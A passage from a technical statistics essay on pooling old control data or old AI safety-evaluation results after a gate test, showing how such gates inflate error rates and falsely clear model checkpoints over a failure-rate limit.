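Drift raised the error rate further, to a peak of 9.92% at a drift of 0.2. The rate then fell to 8.08% at the margin and to about 5% at a drift of 0.5. Xu and colleagues also tried a power prior, a Bayesian method that gives outside data partial weight instead of accepting or rejecting them outright. Its error rate with no drift was 5.22%, close enough to 5% for chance to explain the gap, but it reached 16.78% at a drift of 0.3. At a drift of 0.7, well past the point where the gate stopped admitting the outside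 controls, the power prior's error rate was still 8.55%.

### Why moderate drift does the most damage

The peak lies inside the margin because more drift makes the pooled test more misleading but also makes the gate less likely to pass. The table below separates these two effects using the earlier example with 100, 100 and 200 participants, because its precision is almost the same as the ALS simulation's. The first four columns come from a calculation with the normal distribution, and the last gives Xu and colleagues' simulated rates for positive and negative drift.

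| Drift | Chance of pooling | Chance of a false positive if pooled | Calculated error rate of the whole procedure | Simulated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 5% | 6.7% | 6.58% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 9% | 8.3% | 7.84%, 8.82% |
| 0.2 | 32% | 21% | 9.7% | 9.92%, 9.79% |
| 0.3 (the margin) | 10% | 41% | 7.8% | 8.08%, 7.44% |
| 0.4 | 2% | 64% | 5.7% | 5.64%, 5.37% |

At a drift of 0.2, the pooled comparison is off by $w$ times the drift, or 0.13, which is more than one standard error. About a fifth of pooled tests therefore give a false positive, and the gate still pools in about a third of samples. When the drift equals the margin, pooled tests give false positives twice as often, but the gate allows pooling in only a tenth of samples, as its 10% level requires. The gate works as designed in both cases, because the 10% limit on pooling applies only when the drift is at or above the margin.

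Larger samples make this much worse if the margin stays fixed. If every group in the example were ten times as large and the drift were 0.2, the gate would correctly find the drift to be below 0.3 about 90% of the time and pool the data. The pooled comparison would still be off by 0.13, which would now be more than three and a half standard errors, and the procedure's error rate would be about 87%. Freeman found a related pattern in crossover trials, where larger samples made the two-stage analysis perform poorly at smaller amounts of carryover. A developer who collects more data therefore also needs a smaller margin.

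### Four corrections

Xu and colleagues evaluate four ways to bring the error rate back to 5% when there is no drift.

The variance correction treats the whole procedure as a single statistic, equal to $Y_3$ when the gate passes and $Y_1$ when it fails. The analyst estimates this statistic's standard deviation and rejects the null hypothesis if the statistic is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero. With no drift, the combined statistic varies more than $Y_3$ does, so a pooled result has to be more extreme than usual to count as significant.

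Li and colleagues had already proposed the common cut-off in 2020. They replaced 1.96 with a larger number, used whether or not the gate passes, and chose it so that the total error rate with no drift is 5%. In the example with 100, 100 and 200 participants, the cut-off is about 2.09, which means each test runs at the 3.6% level.

With a fixed split, the analyst decides in advance how much of the 5% error allowance to allot to each outcome of the gate. In the same example, an even split means testing at the 4.1% level after the gate fails and at the 3.3% level after it passes. A poor split can reduce power. With a margin of 0.25 and a gate level of 5%, the gate passes only 31% of the time. Reserving three quarters of the allowance for passes leaves so little for failures that power drops to 73%, compared with about 80% for the trial alone.

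The pooled-only correction keeps the cut-off at 1.96 when the data fail the pre-test and raises it only for pooled results. In the example, the raised cut-off is about 2.21, a 2.7% significance level. $Y_1$ would have produced false positives at the same rate in the samples that pass, so switching to the pooled statistic no longer adds errors. Xu and colleagues' printed formula for this correction omits a necessary first step, dividing $\theta$ by the standard error of $Y_2$.

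The table compares the methods in the ALS simulation. Power is the chance of detecting a treatment that lowers the death rate by about a third. The worst figures are the highest error rate and the lowest power across all levels of drift.

| Method | Error, no drift | Worst error | Power, no drift | Worst power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside controls | 4.96% | 5.37% | 80.74% | 80.41% |
| Uncorrected gate | 6.58% | 9.92% | 88.43% | 80.53% |
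| Variance correction | 3.82% | 6.49% | 82.73% | 75.05% |
| Common cut-off | 4.76% | 8.13% | 86.39% | 76.65% |
| Fixed split | 4.85% | 7.93% | 86.05% | 77.49% |
| Pooled-only correction | 5.07% | 8.05% | 85.62% | 78.37% |
| Power prior | 5.22% | 16.78% | 92.51% | 69.00% |

When there is no drift, all four corrections keep the error rate at or below 5%, allowing for chance variation. The uncorrected gate appeared to add almost 8 points of power, but part of that gain came from its higher error rate. The common cut-off, the fixed split and the pooled-only correction keep about 5 to 6 points of the gain, while the variance correction keeps only 2 because it overcorrects.

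None of the corrections holds the error rate at 5% when there is drift. Xu and colleagues say the variance correction keeps it almost below 6% in every scenario, but their results reach 6.49%. The other three reach about 8%, and even at a drift of 0.1, a third of the margin, their error rates are between 5.8% and 6.7%. They compensate for the correlation between the gate and the fallback test, but they can't remove the bias from unsuitable old data.

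Drift can also leave a corrected procedure with less power than the trial would have had without outside controls. If the outside controls lived longer than the trial's own, pooling hides part of the treatment's benefit, and the variance correction's power falls to 75%. The common cut-off and the fixed split also lose power when drift is so large that the pre-test never allows pooling. They still apply a stricter test than necessary, and their power stays around 77% to 79%. The pooled-only correction returns to the ordinary test in that case, so it loses no power.

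Xu and colleagues consider the pooled-only correction a reasonable compromise, and it suits a developer who wants to reuse the controls from an old novice trial. Drift may well be small in that case, and if it is, the developer gains about 5 points of power. If the new recruits are very different, the old controls will usually fail the gate and the developer will be no worse off. The risk is that the gate often misses a moderate difference.

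### A bound on bias that fails inside the margin

For the variance correction, Xu and colleagues offer a guarantee that is supposed to survive drift. They state that the average bias in the estimated treatment effect can never exceed

$$w\,\theta\,\alpha_{EQ},$$

where $\alpha_{EQ}$ is the gate's error level. A developer could calculate this figure before the trial starts, and Xu and colleagues use it to derive a limit on the Type I error rate too.

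The first part of the argument is sound. Bias arises only when the gate passes, and then $Y_2$ lies between $-\theta$ and $\theta$, so the average bias is at most $w\theta$ times the chance of pooling. The next step replaces the chance of pooling with $\alpha_{EQ}$, but this replacement is valid only when the drift is at or beyond the margin.

In the example with 100, 100 and 200 participants, $w$ is 0.67, $\theta$ is 0.143 and $\alpha_{EQ}$ is 10%, so the bound is 0.0095. By the normal calculation, the bias is 0.006 at the margin, which is below the bound, but 0.016 at a drift of 0.15, which is about 1.7 times the bound. A valid bound would replace $\alpha_{EQ}$ with the highest chance of passing the gate, which is 75.7% and occurs when there is no drift. This bound is 0.072, more than four times the largest bias that can occur.

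The limit on the Type I error rate also fails. It is about 5.4% in the example, but the error rate with the variance correction reached 6.49% in the ALS simulation. Part of the gap comes from the faulty bound on bias. The rest arises because the derivation treats the bias as a small, constant shift in a normally distributed statistic, when it varies widely between samples. At a drift of 0.2, the bias averages only about a tenth of a standard error. In two thirds of the samples, the data are not pooled and the statistic does not shift. In the remaining third, it shifts by more than a full standard error, and these samples produce most of the false positives.

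A developer can calculate the error rate at each possible drift, as in the table of calculated and simulated rates, and report the largest, instead of using the bound. For the uncorrected gate in this example, the largest rate is nearly 10%, about twice the nominal level.

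## How often does the gate clear a model that is over the limit?

The worst-case error rate of nearly 10% comes from a baseline comparison. Most safety evaluations instead claim that a model is under a fixed limit, and pooling then adds the old results to the estimate for the model being judged. Feng and colleagues guarantee a cap on the rate of false clearance when every result comes from the model being certified, but 2,000 of the developer's 2,400 pooled results come from a different model.

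The rates below are calculated, not measured on real checkpoints. They show how the gates and final tests perform on the running example, with a limit of 5%, 2,000 old results and 400 new ones. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations assume that both failure counts are normally distributed, and they use the observed rates to compute each gate's standard error. The new checkpoint's true failure rate is set at exactly 5%, where a false clearance is most likely.

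### How pooling moves the pass mark

On the new sample alone, the model passes with 12 or fewer failures. The pooled sample has a cut-off of about 4.3%, which allows 102 failures in 2,400. If the old sample contains its expected 60 failures, the model can pass with up to 42 in the new sample. That is an observed failure rate of 10.5%, more than twice the limit.

Calderazzo and Kopp-Schneider (2022), in *Robust incorporation of historical information with known type I error rate inflation*, give a general formula for this shift when a trial has a single group and a normally distributed outcome. For failure rates it becomes

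$$\frac{L-\hat p_{new}}{SE_L} > z\sqrt{1+r} \;-\; r\,\frac{L-\hat p_{old}}{SE_L},$$

where $r$ is the number of old results per new one and $SE_L$ is the new sample's standard error at the limit, here 1.09 points. The left side counts how many standard errors the new sample lies below the limit. Without old results, $r$ is zero and the new sample has to be 1.645 standard errors below.

Adding old results raises the first term on the right, which makes the test stricter. It also subtracts a second term, which depends on how far the old rate is below the limit. With five old results per new one and an old rate of 3%, the right side is 4.03 minus 9.18, or −5.15. The new sample's rate can therefore be five standard errors above the limit and the model will still pass.

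The two effects cancel when the old sample's observed rate is about 4.5%, or 90 failures in 2,000. Below that rate, pooling makes the test easier for the new checkpoint to pass, and above it pooling makes the test harder.

### Two routes to a false clearance

With a gate, a model over the limit can pass in two ways:

$$P(\text{false clearance}) = P(\text{gate passes, pooled test clears}) + P(\text{gate fails, new sample clears alone}).$$

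The table gives both parts for an old checkpoint with a true rate of 3% and a new one at 5%. The last column shows what the developer gains if retraining instead left the rate at 3%.

| Rule | Gate passes, pooled test clears | Gate fails, new sample clears alone | Total false clearance | Chance of clearing an unchanged model at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New results only | – | – | 5% | 60% |
| Always pool | – | – | 99.5% | almost 100% |
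| Difference gate, 5% level | 60% | under 1% | about 60% | 99% |
| Equivalence gate, 2-point margin | 6% | 2% | 8% | 69% |
| Equivalence gate, 3-point margin | 25% | almost 0% | 25% | 91% |

A developer who always pools clears this model almost every time. The difference gate reduces that to 60%, which is the chance that the gate misses the drift, because the pooled test clears the model in nearly every case where pooling is allowed. For the same reason, the 3-point equivalence gate clears it 25% of the time. The 2-point gate allows pooling in about 6% of samples, slightly below the 7% given earlier, because this calculation also accounts for chance variation in the old sample, which shifts the gate's cut-off.

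Every gate protects against a large deterioration. If the new checkpoint's true rate were 8%, always pooling would still clear it 87% of the time, but the difference gate would clear it only about 3% of the time. A 5-point rise is easy to detect with 400 prompts, unlike a 2-point rise.

An exact calculation gives similar results. Suppose the old sample has exactly 60 failures, which the developer already knows when the new evaluation starts. By the binomial distribution, a new checkpoint with a true failure rate of 5% passes 65% of the time with the difference gate, 6% with the 2-point margin and 21% with the 3-point margin. On the new results alone, it would pass 3.6% of the time, because failures come in whole numbers and at most 12 are allowed.

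*Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* measured something close to this in simulated drug trials. It covered six cases in which analysts use a drug's estimated effect in adults to help judge its effect in a new group of patients, usually children. The old data therefore concern the same quantity that the trial is meant to judge. When the drug had no effect in the new group, analysts who used only the new data wrongly declared success in 2.5% of trials, the intended rate. Those who always pooled did so in a median of 95.7% of trials. The median ranged from 3.9% to 38.4% for difference gates, depending on the significance level, and from 2.6% to 79.7% for equivalence gates, depending on the level and the margin.

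An equivalence gate can therefore be nearly harmless or worse than any difference gate in that study. An equivalence gate with a very small margin, which stopped using the adult data at the slightest sign of conflict, was one of the settings that added no error.

### The margin and the distance to the limit

For a threshold claim, the safety of an equivalence gate depends largely on how its margin compares with the distance between the old checkpoint's true rate and the limit.

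Suppose the old rate is below the limit by at least the margin. Any new checkpoint at or over the limit then differs from the old one by at least the margin, so pooling the two would be false reuse. The gate allows that with a probability no greater than its own level, $\alpha_{gate}$. If the gate fails, the new sample has to pass by itself, and the chance that it does so is at most the final test's level, $\alpha$. Adding the two gives

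$$P(\text{false clearance}) \le \alpha_{gate} + \alpha \quad\text{if}\quad p_{old} \le L - M.$$

With both levels at 5%, the bound is 10%. It holds for any old sample size and any conclusion from the pooled test, because it counts every pooled result as an error. But the gate must keep to its stated level. A gate that estimates its standard error from the observed rates can exceed 5%, as in the earlier 7% figure, and the bound then rises by the excess.

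The 2-point margin meets the condition exactly when the old rate is 3%, and its false clearance rate of 8% is under the bound. The increase in error and the gain in power are both small because, with 60 old failures, pooling changes the verdict only when there are exactly 13 new ones.

If the old rate is less than the margin away from the limit, the proof fails at its first step. A new checkpoint at the limit then differs from the old one by less than the margin, so the gate treats the two as equivalent and its 5% level no longer applies. The next table shows the effect for the 3-point margin, with the new checkpoint's true rate fixed at 5% and the old checkpoint's true rate varying.

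| True rate of the old checkpoint | Chance that the gate passes | Chance of clearing if the developer always pools | False clearance with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | almost 100% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 15% | almost 100% | 15% |
| 3% | 25% | 99.5% | 25% |
| 3.5% | 37% | 91% | 35% |
| 4% | 50% | 60% | 34% |
| 4.5% | 60% | 23% | 18% |
| 5% | 62% | 5% | 8% |

Only the first row satisfies the condition. The false clearance rate then rises, peaks at about 37% when the old rate is 3.7%, and falls again. As in the baseline comparison, moderate drift causes the most false clearances, because the old results are then good enough to clear the model and similar enough to the new ones to pass the gate. In the last row the two checkpoints are identical, but the rate still exceeds 5% because the same new results are used both to choose the test and as data in it.

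The peak was much lower in the ALS simulation by Xu and colleagues, because the outside controls shifted the pooled estimate by little more than one standard error. Here, old results make up five sixths of the pooled sample, so a drift of 1.3 points shifts the pooled failure rate by 1.1 points, or about two and a half standard errors.

The gate still limits the error rate, unlike unconditional pooling. In *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025) note that the error rate can approach 0 or 1 when analysts give outside controls a fixed weight and the true control rate drifts. Methods that reduce the weight when the outside and current data conflict keep the error rate below a ceiling, but analysts have to find that ceiling by simulation. A scan like the one above finds it for a threshold claim. The ceiling is 37%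 for the 3-point margin, while the difference gate's false clearance rate reaches about 72% when the old rate is 3.5%.

The condition for the 10% bound concerns the old checkpoint's true rate, which a developer can only estimate. With 60 failures in 2,000, the observed rate is 3%, but the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is about 3.6%. If the true rate were 3.5%, the 2-point margin would no longer meet the condition, and the gate's false clearance rate would be about 12%. The cautious choice is to measure the distance from 3.6%, which leaves a margin of 1.4 points. With 400 new prompts, a gate with that margin would almost never pass.

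### A trial with 40 children

*Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) gives a small example of a threshold claim of this kind. A trial of 40 children is meant to show that more than 20% of children respond to a cancer treatment. In earlier data, 12 of 40 adults (30%) responded to the same treatment. Success here means exceeding the threshold, so the adult rate is on the favourable side.

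Without the adults, the trial succeeds if at least 13 children respond. At a true response rate of 20%, this happens 4.3% of the time. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues then apply a difference gate, Fisher's exact test at the 20% level, which pools the two groups if between 7 and 18 children respond. The pooled test requires 23 responses from the 80 patients. Twelve adults responded, so 11 responses from children are enough.

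By the binomial distribution, at least 11 of 40 children respond 16% of the time when the true rate is 20%. The gate doesn't change this figure, because it passes for every count from 11 to 18, and with 19 or more responses the trial succeeds with or without the adult data. A developer who pooled the data without a preliminary test would reach the same verdict for every possible result.

Kopp-Schneider and colleagues chose adult data just past the threshold because the inflation is most striking there. They say the effect would have been less obvious if the adult rate had been far from 20%, at least for methods that respond to conflict between the two groups. The same pattern appears in the scan of old failure rates, where the gate performs worst when the old checkpoint's failure rate is moderately below the limit and better when it is very low.

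### When the old checkpoint was worse

Retraining can also reduce a failure rate, and pooling in the old results can then fail a model that should pass. Suppose the old checkpoint fails 5% of the time and the new one 3%. Judged on the 400 new results alone, the new checkpoint has a 60% chance of passing. If the developer always pools, that chance is 18%, because the old sample is expected to contribute 100 of the 102 failures allowed.

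The gates prevent most of this loss. The chance of clearing the new checkpoint is 58% with the difference gate and 63% with the 3-point equivalence gate. When the new sample is good enough to clear the model alone, it usually also looks much better than the old one, so the gate discards the old results. The new samples that the gate allows to be pooled tend to have too many failures to clear the model anyway. The 63% is slightly higher than the rate for new results alone because the old sample sometimes looks better than it should, and pooling then helps the new model.

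This protection also depends on the margin. With a 4-point margin, the gate can pool the two samples even when the new one looks considerably better than the old one, and the chance of clearing the safe model falls to about 45%.

### What a larger old sample changes

A longer record of old results does little to make pooling safer. Suppose there were 20,000 old results instead of 2,000, with the old checkpoint still at 3% and the new one at 5%. Always pooling would clear the new checkpoint practically every time. The difference gate would falsely clear it about 57% of the time, down from 60%. The equivalence gate's false clearance rate would stay at about 8% with a 2-point margin and rise from 25% to 27% with a 3-point margin.

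These changes are small because most of the uncertainty in the difference between the checkpoints comes from the 400 new results, so adding more old results hardly improves the gate's ability to detect drift.

The larger old sample raises false clearance much more when the old rate is nearer the limit. With the 3-point margin, false clearance rises from 34% to 56% at an old rate of 4%, and from 18% to about 67% at an old rate of 4.5%. With 2,000 old results, the pooled test often failed in these cases because it couldn't show that a rate so close to 5% was below the limit. With 20,000 it usually can, but the result mostly reflects the old checkpoint, which was below the limit.

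As the old sample grows, the pooled rate approaches the old rate. If the old rate is under the limit, the pooled test eventually clears every new checkpoint that passes the gate, so the gate becomes the only real test of the new model. For an old rate just below 5%, the false clearance rate approaches 80%. The 2-point margin with an old rate of 3% avoids this problem because the bound does not depend on the size of the old sample.

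### When failures are rare

Many safety limits are much lower than 5%, and rare failures make it more tempting to reuse old results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer once in a thousand prompts has a 73.1% chance of giving none on the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, and the largest test set in the review has 2,100. For a model that gives a harmful answer once in a hundred prompts, 299 are enough.

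The normal approximation also becomes unreliable at such low rates. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out that the usual standard error is zero when a model passes every question or fails every question, which implies complete certainty however small the sample. In their simulations, which cover all levels of accuracy, nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

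A standard error of zero can make a gate pass two checkpoints as alike when they are not. Suppose the limit is 1%. The old checkpoint has a true rate of 0.1% and 1,000 results, and the new checkpoint is exactly at the limit and has 100 results. The developer uses an equivalence gate with a margin of 0.5 percentage points. The old rate is 0.9 points below the limit, which is more than the margin, so the condition for the bound is met and the false clearance rate should be at most 10%.

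Suppose the old sample has one failure and the new sample has none. The new sample then adds nothing to the estimated standard error, which is only 0.1 points. The observed difference is also 0.1 points, well under the gate's cut-off of about 0.34, so the developer pools the samples. With one failure in 1,100, the pooled sample easily clears the limit. If the new sample has even one failure, its standard error rises to about one point and the samples can't pass the gate.

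The verdict therefore depends on whether the new sample has any failures. A checkpoint with a failure rate at the 1% limit passes all 100 new prompts with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. It also fails the gate if the old sample has three or more failures, which happens about 8% of the time. Exact binomial probabilities for both samples give a false clearance rate of about 34%, more than three times the bound. The new results alone would never clear this model, because 100 prompts are too few to show that it meets a 1% limit, even with no failures.

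Bowyer and colleagues recommend other intervals for small samples, such as the Wilson interval, and consider the exact Clopper-Pearson interval too wide in practice. For a gate, an interval that is too wide is safer than one that is too narrow, because it leads the developer to discard old results. A new checkpoint at the edge of the margin, with a rate of 0.6%, would produce 100 clean results 55% of the time. A clean sample of this size is therefore no evidence that the drift is below the margin, and an exact gate should not pass the checkpoint.

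Even if the developer knew that the old rate was exactly 0.1%, an exact gate at the 5% level would need 498 clean prompts. That is more than the 299 needed to clear the 1% limit without any old results.

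## Can the error guarantee be restored after the gate?

The excess errors described so far have two causes. The gate and the final test use the same new results, so an unlucky sample distorts both. The old results may also be biased, because every gate admits some that differ from the new ones. A remedy must address both causes to restore the 5% cap. The four corrections by Xu and colleagues address only the reuse of the new results.

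### Splitting the sample

The simplest way to break the link between the gate and the final test is to use different data for each. The developer could run the gate on 200 of the new results and keep the other 200 for the final test.

Full independence between the gate and the pooled test requires splitting the old results too, with 1,000 for the gate and 1,000 for pooling. If all 2,000 are used for both, the gate is more likely to pass when the old samples happen to resemble the new ones, and those same samples then enter the pooled test. With no drift, this remaining dependence pushes the error rate slightly below 5%, by the Gaussian correlation inequality.

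Splitting does not reduce bias, and it weakens the gate. The table extends the earlier calculation for a limit of 5% and an old checkpoint at 3%.

| Rule | False clearance, new checkpoint at 5% | Chance of clearing an unchanged model at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| New results only, all 400 | 5% | 60% |
| Difference gate, no split | 60% | 99% |
| Difference gate, both samples halved | 74% | 93% |
| Equivalence gate, 3-point margin, no split | 25% | 91% |
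| Equivalence gate, 3-point margin, both samples halved | 19% | 64% |
| Equivalence gate, 2-point margin, both samples halved | 5% | 33% |

With half the data, the difference gate misses the 2-point rise about 82% of the time, up from 60%. The 3-point equivalence gate becomes harder to pass, which lowers false clearance a little but removes most of the benefit of pooling. With this gate, the developer is 4 points more likely to clear a good model than with the 400 new results alone, but the false clearance rate is almost four times as high. The 2-point gate almost never passes, so using it in effect discards 200 new results.

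### Calibrating to the worst drift

Another approach is to find the drift that causes the most errors and tighten the final test until the error rate at that drift is 5%. This covers both faults if a worst drift exists. Test-then-pool has one because its excess of Type I errors is bounded, as *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* notes.

In the baseline comparison with 100 treated participants, 100 current controls and 200 old ones, the common cut-off of 2.09 standard errors kept the error rate at or below 5% only when there was no drift. By the same normal calculation, a cut-off of about 2.33, which means running each test at the 2% level, does so for any amount of drift.

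Calibrating the procedure to restore the error guarantee removes the whole gain in power from pooling. Consider a treatment effect that the trial would detect 80% of the time without old controls. With no drift, the calibrated procedure also detects it about 80% of the time. If the drift is so large that the gate always fails, power drops to 68%.

A developer who can rule out large drifts on other grounds can use a lower cut-off. If the drift cannot exceed 0.1 standard deviations, a cut-off of about 2.20 is enough to restore the guarantee, and power with no drift is about 83%. The guarantee then depends on that assumption, which the gate cannot check with samples of this size.

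The result is worse for a threshold claim. Once the old results are known, the verdict depends only on the number of new failures. Allowing 13 failures in 400 instead of 12 would raise the false clearance rate from 3.6% to about 6%, so a rule that keeps to the 5% cap can't allow more failures than a test on the new results alone does.

### Leaving the old controls out of the shuffle

For baseline comparisons, Yang and colleagues instead accept that the old controls may be biased and build a final test in which that bias doesn't count as evidence of a treatment effect.

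Their gate compares whole distributions of outcomes, using a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that scores how similar two outcomes are. A common choice scores identical outcomes 1 and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared distance between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

$$D^2(P,Q) = E\,k(X,X') + E\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,E\,k(X,Y),$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $P$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from $Q$. It adds the average similarity within each distribution and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. With a suitable kernel, the distance is zero only if the distributions are identical, so it can pick up a change in spread that leaves the mean the same. For pass/fail outcomes there is nothing beyond the rate to detect, and the MMD is just the difference in rates multiplied by a constant.

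The gate is an equivalence gate with a margin $\theta$ on this distance. The developer pools if the observed distance is below $\theta$ by more than an allowance for sampling error. This allowance comes from the triangle inequality, which implies that the true distance between the two control groups can exceed the observed one by at most the sum of two errors. Each error is the distance between a sample and the distribution it came from. Yang and colleagues use bootstrapping, repeatedly resampling the observed data with replacement, to estimate how large this sum can be.

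The final test needs to know how large a difference chance alone would produce. An ordinary permutation test answers this by shuffling participants between the treated group and the pooled controls. But if the old controls differ from the current ones, the treated group and the pooled controls differ even when the treatment does nothing, so shuffling them together gives the wrong answer. Partial permutation shuffles only the current participants:

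1. Measure the distance between the treated group and the pooled controls.
2. Mix the current controls with the treated participants, and deal them out at random into groups of the original sizes.
3. Add the old controls, unshuffled, to the new control group and measure the distance again.
4. Repeat many times, and reject the null hypothesis if the original distance is among the largest 5%.

If the treatment has no effect, the treated participants and the current controls come from the same source, so any assignment of them to the two groups was as likely as the real one. The old controls contribute the same bias under every assignment.

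Partial bootstrap follows the same idea. It draws a treated group and a control group, with replacement, from the current controls, and the old group from the old controls. Its statistic measures how much further the treated group is from the pooled controls than the current controls are.

### The reported results

Yang and colleagues simulated trials with 100 treated participants, 50 current controls and 100 old controls. In one scenario, the treatment had no effect and the old controls' mean was 0.2 standard deviations above the current controls' mean. Across four kernel widths, with 1,000 runs per setting, the bootstrap version rejected the null hypothesis in 6.4% to 7.4% of runs and the permutation version in 5.1% to 6.5%.

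Yang and colleagues describe this as consistent control of the Type I error, which is generous for the bootstrap. With 1,000 runs and a true rate of 5%, about 95% of results should fall between 3.6% and 6.4%. Three of the four bootstrap rates are above that range, while only one permutation rate is slightly above it.

The margin in these runs was 0.4 on the MMD scale. For two normal distributions and the kernel width that Yang and colleagues recommend, this corresponds to means nearly one standard deviation apart, more than three times the margin suggested by Li and colleagues. The gate was still fairly strict, because 50 current controls leave a lot of sampling error. In the runs with no treatment effect, it passed 31% of the time at the recommended width and 81% at the largest width.

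Pooling can also hide part of a real effect. In the simulations with the largest kernel width, the bootstrap version detected a treatment that lowered the mean by 0.4 standard deviations 74% of the time, but one that raised it by the same amount only 58% of the time. The old controls had a higher mean than the current ones, so pooling exaggerated the harmful effect and hid part of the beneficial one. With the same relative group sizes, the pooled bootstrap test will not reliably find an effect, however much data is collected, if the old controls differ from the current ones in the same direction as the treated group and by at least three quarters as much.

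Yang and colleagues tested the procedure on data from Prospera, a Mexican programme that paid poor households on conditions such as school attendance. Its evaluation randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 185 to a control group. In each of 1,000 draws, the researchers sampled 200 treated villages and 50 controls from the 1998 data and used the 1997 enrolment rates as old controls. The data passed the gate in 99.4% of draws. The full procedure detected the programme's effect in 61% of draws, compared with 40% for the same kind of test without pooling.

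Because the full data show that the programme raised enrolment, these figures measure only power, not the false positive rate. The old controls were also the same 50 villages as the current controls, observed a year earlier. The theory assumes that old and current controls are independent, but villages with high enrolment in one year probably have high enrolment in the next. Swapping a treated village with a control would then break a real link between the 1997 and 1998 figures, so the shuffled data sets would not be as likely as the original.

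### What the old controls contribute

If the test cancels the bias of the old controls, it is not obvious how they can still add power. Some algebra on the simplest case, a comparison of means or pass rates, gives the answer. Let $\bar Z$ be the mean of all current participants, treated and control, which shuffling cannot change. With $n_t$ treated participants and $n_c$ current controls, the pooled comparison equals

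$$\bar X_t - (1-w)\bar X_c - w\bar X_r = w(\bar Z - \bar X_r) + \left(1 + (1-w)\frac{n_t}{n_c}\right)(\bar X_t - \bar Z).$$

The old controls appear only in the first term on the right, which is the same in every shuffle. In a one-sided test, that term therefore doesn't affect how the real result ranks among the shuffled ones, so the verdict is the same as it would have been without the old controls.

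In a two-sided test, the first term does matter, because it makes the test more sensitive in one direction. If current participants did better than the old controls, the test requires less evidence for a positive effect and more for a negative one. When the treatment works and there is little drift, the test is usually more sensitive in the direction of the true effect. At best, it becomes a one-sided 5% test, which would raise the power of a trial with 80% two-sided power to about 88%.

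In a repeat of the novice trial, where the outcome is whether a participant completes the task, a developer looking only for harmful uplift could declare a one-sided test in advance and get the same gain without any old controls. For richer outcomes, such as a full distribution of scores, the old controls again help only by making the test more sensitive to some kinds of difference than to others. This can be more useful for richer outcomes because two distributions can differ in many ways.

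### The gate changes when labels are swapped

Partial permutation is exact for a developer who always pools, meaning that the false positive rate is at most 5% with a finite sample and any amount of drift. A gate complicates this because it depends on the scores of the current controls but not on those of the treated group. Swapping the labels of a high-scoring control and a low-scoring treated participant can therefore change whether the sample passes. As a result, among the samples that pass, the real assignment of labels is no longer one of many equally likely assignments.

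Yang and colleagues recognise that they need a result for samples that have passed the gate, and offer a proof for partial permutation. The proof appears to contain an error that they do not discuss. One step bounds the error rate at 5% conditional on all current participants' outcomes but not on who was treated. The next step assumes that these outcomes and the old sample determine whether the gate is passed, but that also depends on which outcomes belong to the controls. Conditioning on the treatment labels as well would correct the second step but invalidate the first, because the observed distance would then be known and there would be no randomness left over which to define an error rate.

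The error in the theorem matters at realistic sample sizes. The false positive rates below are calculated for a two-sided comparison of means with 100, 100 and 200 participants, using the earlier equivalence gate and partial permutation after pooling. In samples that pass the gate, the rate is about 5% with no drift, 9% at a drift of 0.15 and 12% at a drift of 0.2. If the theorem were correct, the rate would be at most 5% in all three cases.

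The unpooled test has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues rely on the general validity of permutation tests for samples that fail the gate, but the current controls in those samples are often unusual. With no drift, the false positive rate after a failed gate is about 12%, as in Xu and colleagues' design.

The overall error rate is still lower than with the uncorrected gate, where it peaks at nearly 10%. It is just under 7% for drifts up to 0.2 and can't exceed 7.5% in this kind of comparison. That limit is the sum of the error rates on the two sides, which are at most 5% from the leaning test and 2.5% from the ordinary two-sided test. Partial permutation removes almost all of the bias fault but leaves most of the shared-data fault.

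The developer can restore the error guarantee by rerunning the gate inside every shuffle, comparing the shuffled control group with the old controls and using the result to decide whether to pool. Each shuffle then produces a p-value from the whole procedure, and the developer compares the real p-value with the shuffled ones. If the treatment affects nobody's outcome and assignment was random, the real data set is one of many equally likely ones, so the 5% cap on false positives holds exactly for any sample size and any drift. *Externally Controlled Trials* describes a related method in which analysts select individual outside controls instead of accepting or rejecting the whole group, and also use a randomisation test to control the error exactly.

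### Every drift, or all drifts at once

The overall guarantee that Yang and colleagues give is also weaker than it sounds, for a reason that has nothing to do with the faulty step. Write $e_n(\delta)$ for the false positive rate with sample size $n$ and drift $\delta$. They show that

$$\limsup_{n\to\infty} e_n(\delta) \le \alpha \quad \text{for each fixed } \delta.$$

A developer with one trial and an unknown drift needs a stronger, uniform guarantee:

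$$\limsup_{n\to\infty}\ \sup_{\delta}\ e_n(\delta) \le \alpha.$$

Under the first guarantee, the sample size needed to bring the error rate close to 5% may depend on the drift, and there may be no single size that is enough for every drift. An ordinary difference gate at the 5% level, followed by an ordinary pooled test, shows how much the two guarantees can differ.

| Treated, current and old participants | Error rate at a drift of 0.25 | Worst drift | Error rate at the worst drift |
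|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 200 | 17% | 0.25 | 17% |
| 400, 400, 800 | 6% | 0.13 | 17% |
| 1,600, 1,600, 3,200 | 5% | 0.06 | 17% |

In a large enough trial, the gate detects any fixed nonzero drift and discards the old controls, so the error rate approaches 5%. But at every trial size, some smaller drift often gets past the gate and still distorts the pooled test. The worst drift shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as do the standard errors, so the worst error rate does not improve as the trial grows.

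*Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?* (Leeb and Pötscher, 2006) studies regressions in which an analyst first tests whether some variables are needed and then estimates the rest from the same data. A gate makes the same sort of choice, because pooling amounts to dropping the drift from the statistical model. As the sample grows, an analyst can estimate the distribution of the final estimate accurately at each fixed parameter value. Leeb and Pötscher prove that no method, including resampling, can do so uniformly over parameter values, and that the failures occur among values within a distance of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ of each other. A developer therefore can't get a dependable error bar for a gated estimate by bootstrapping it.

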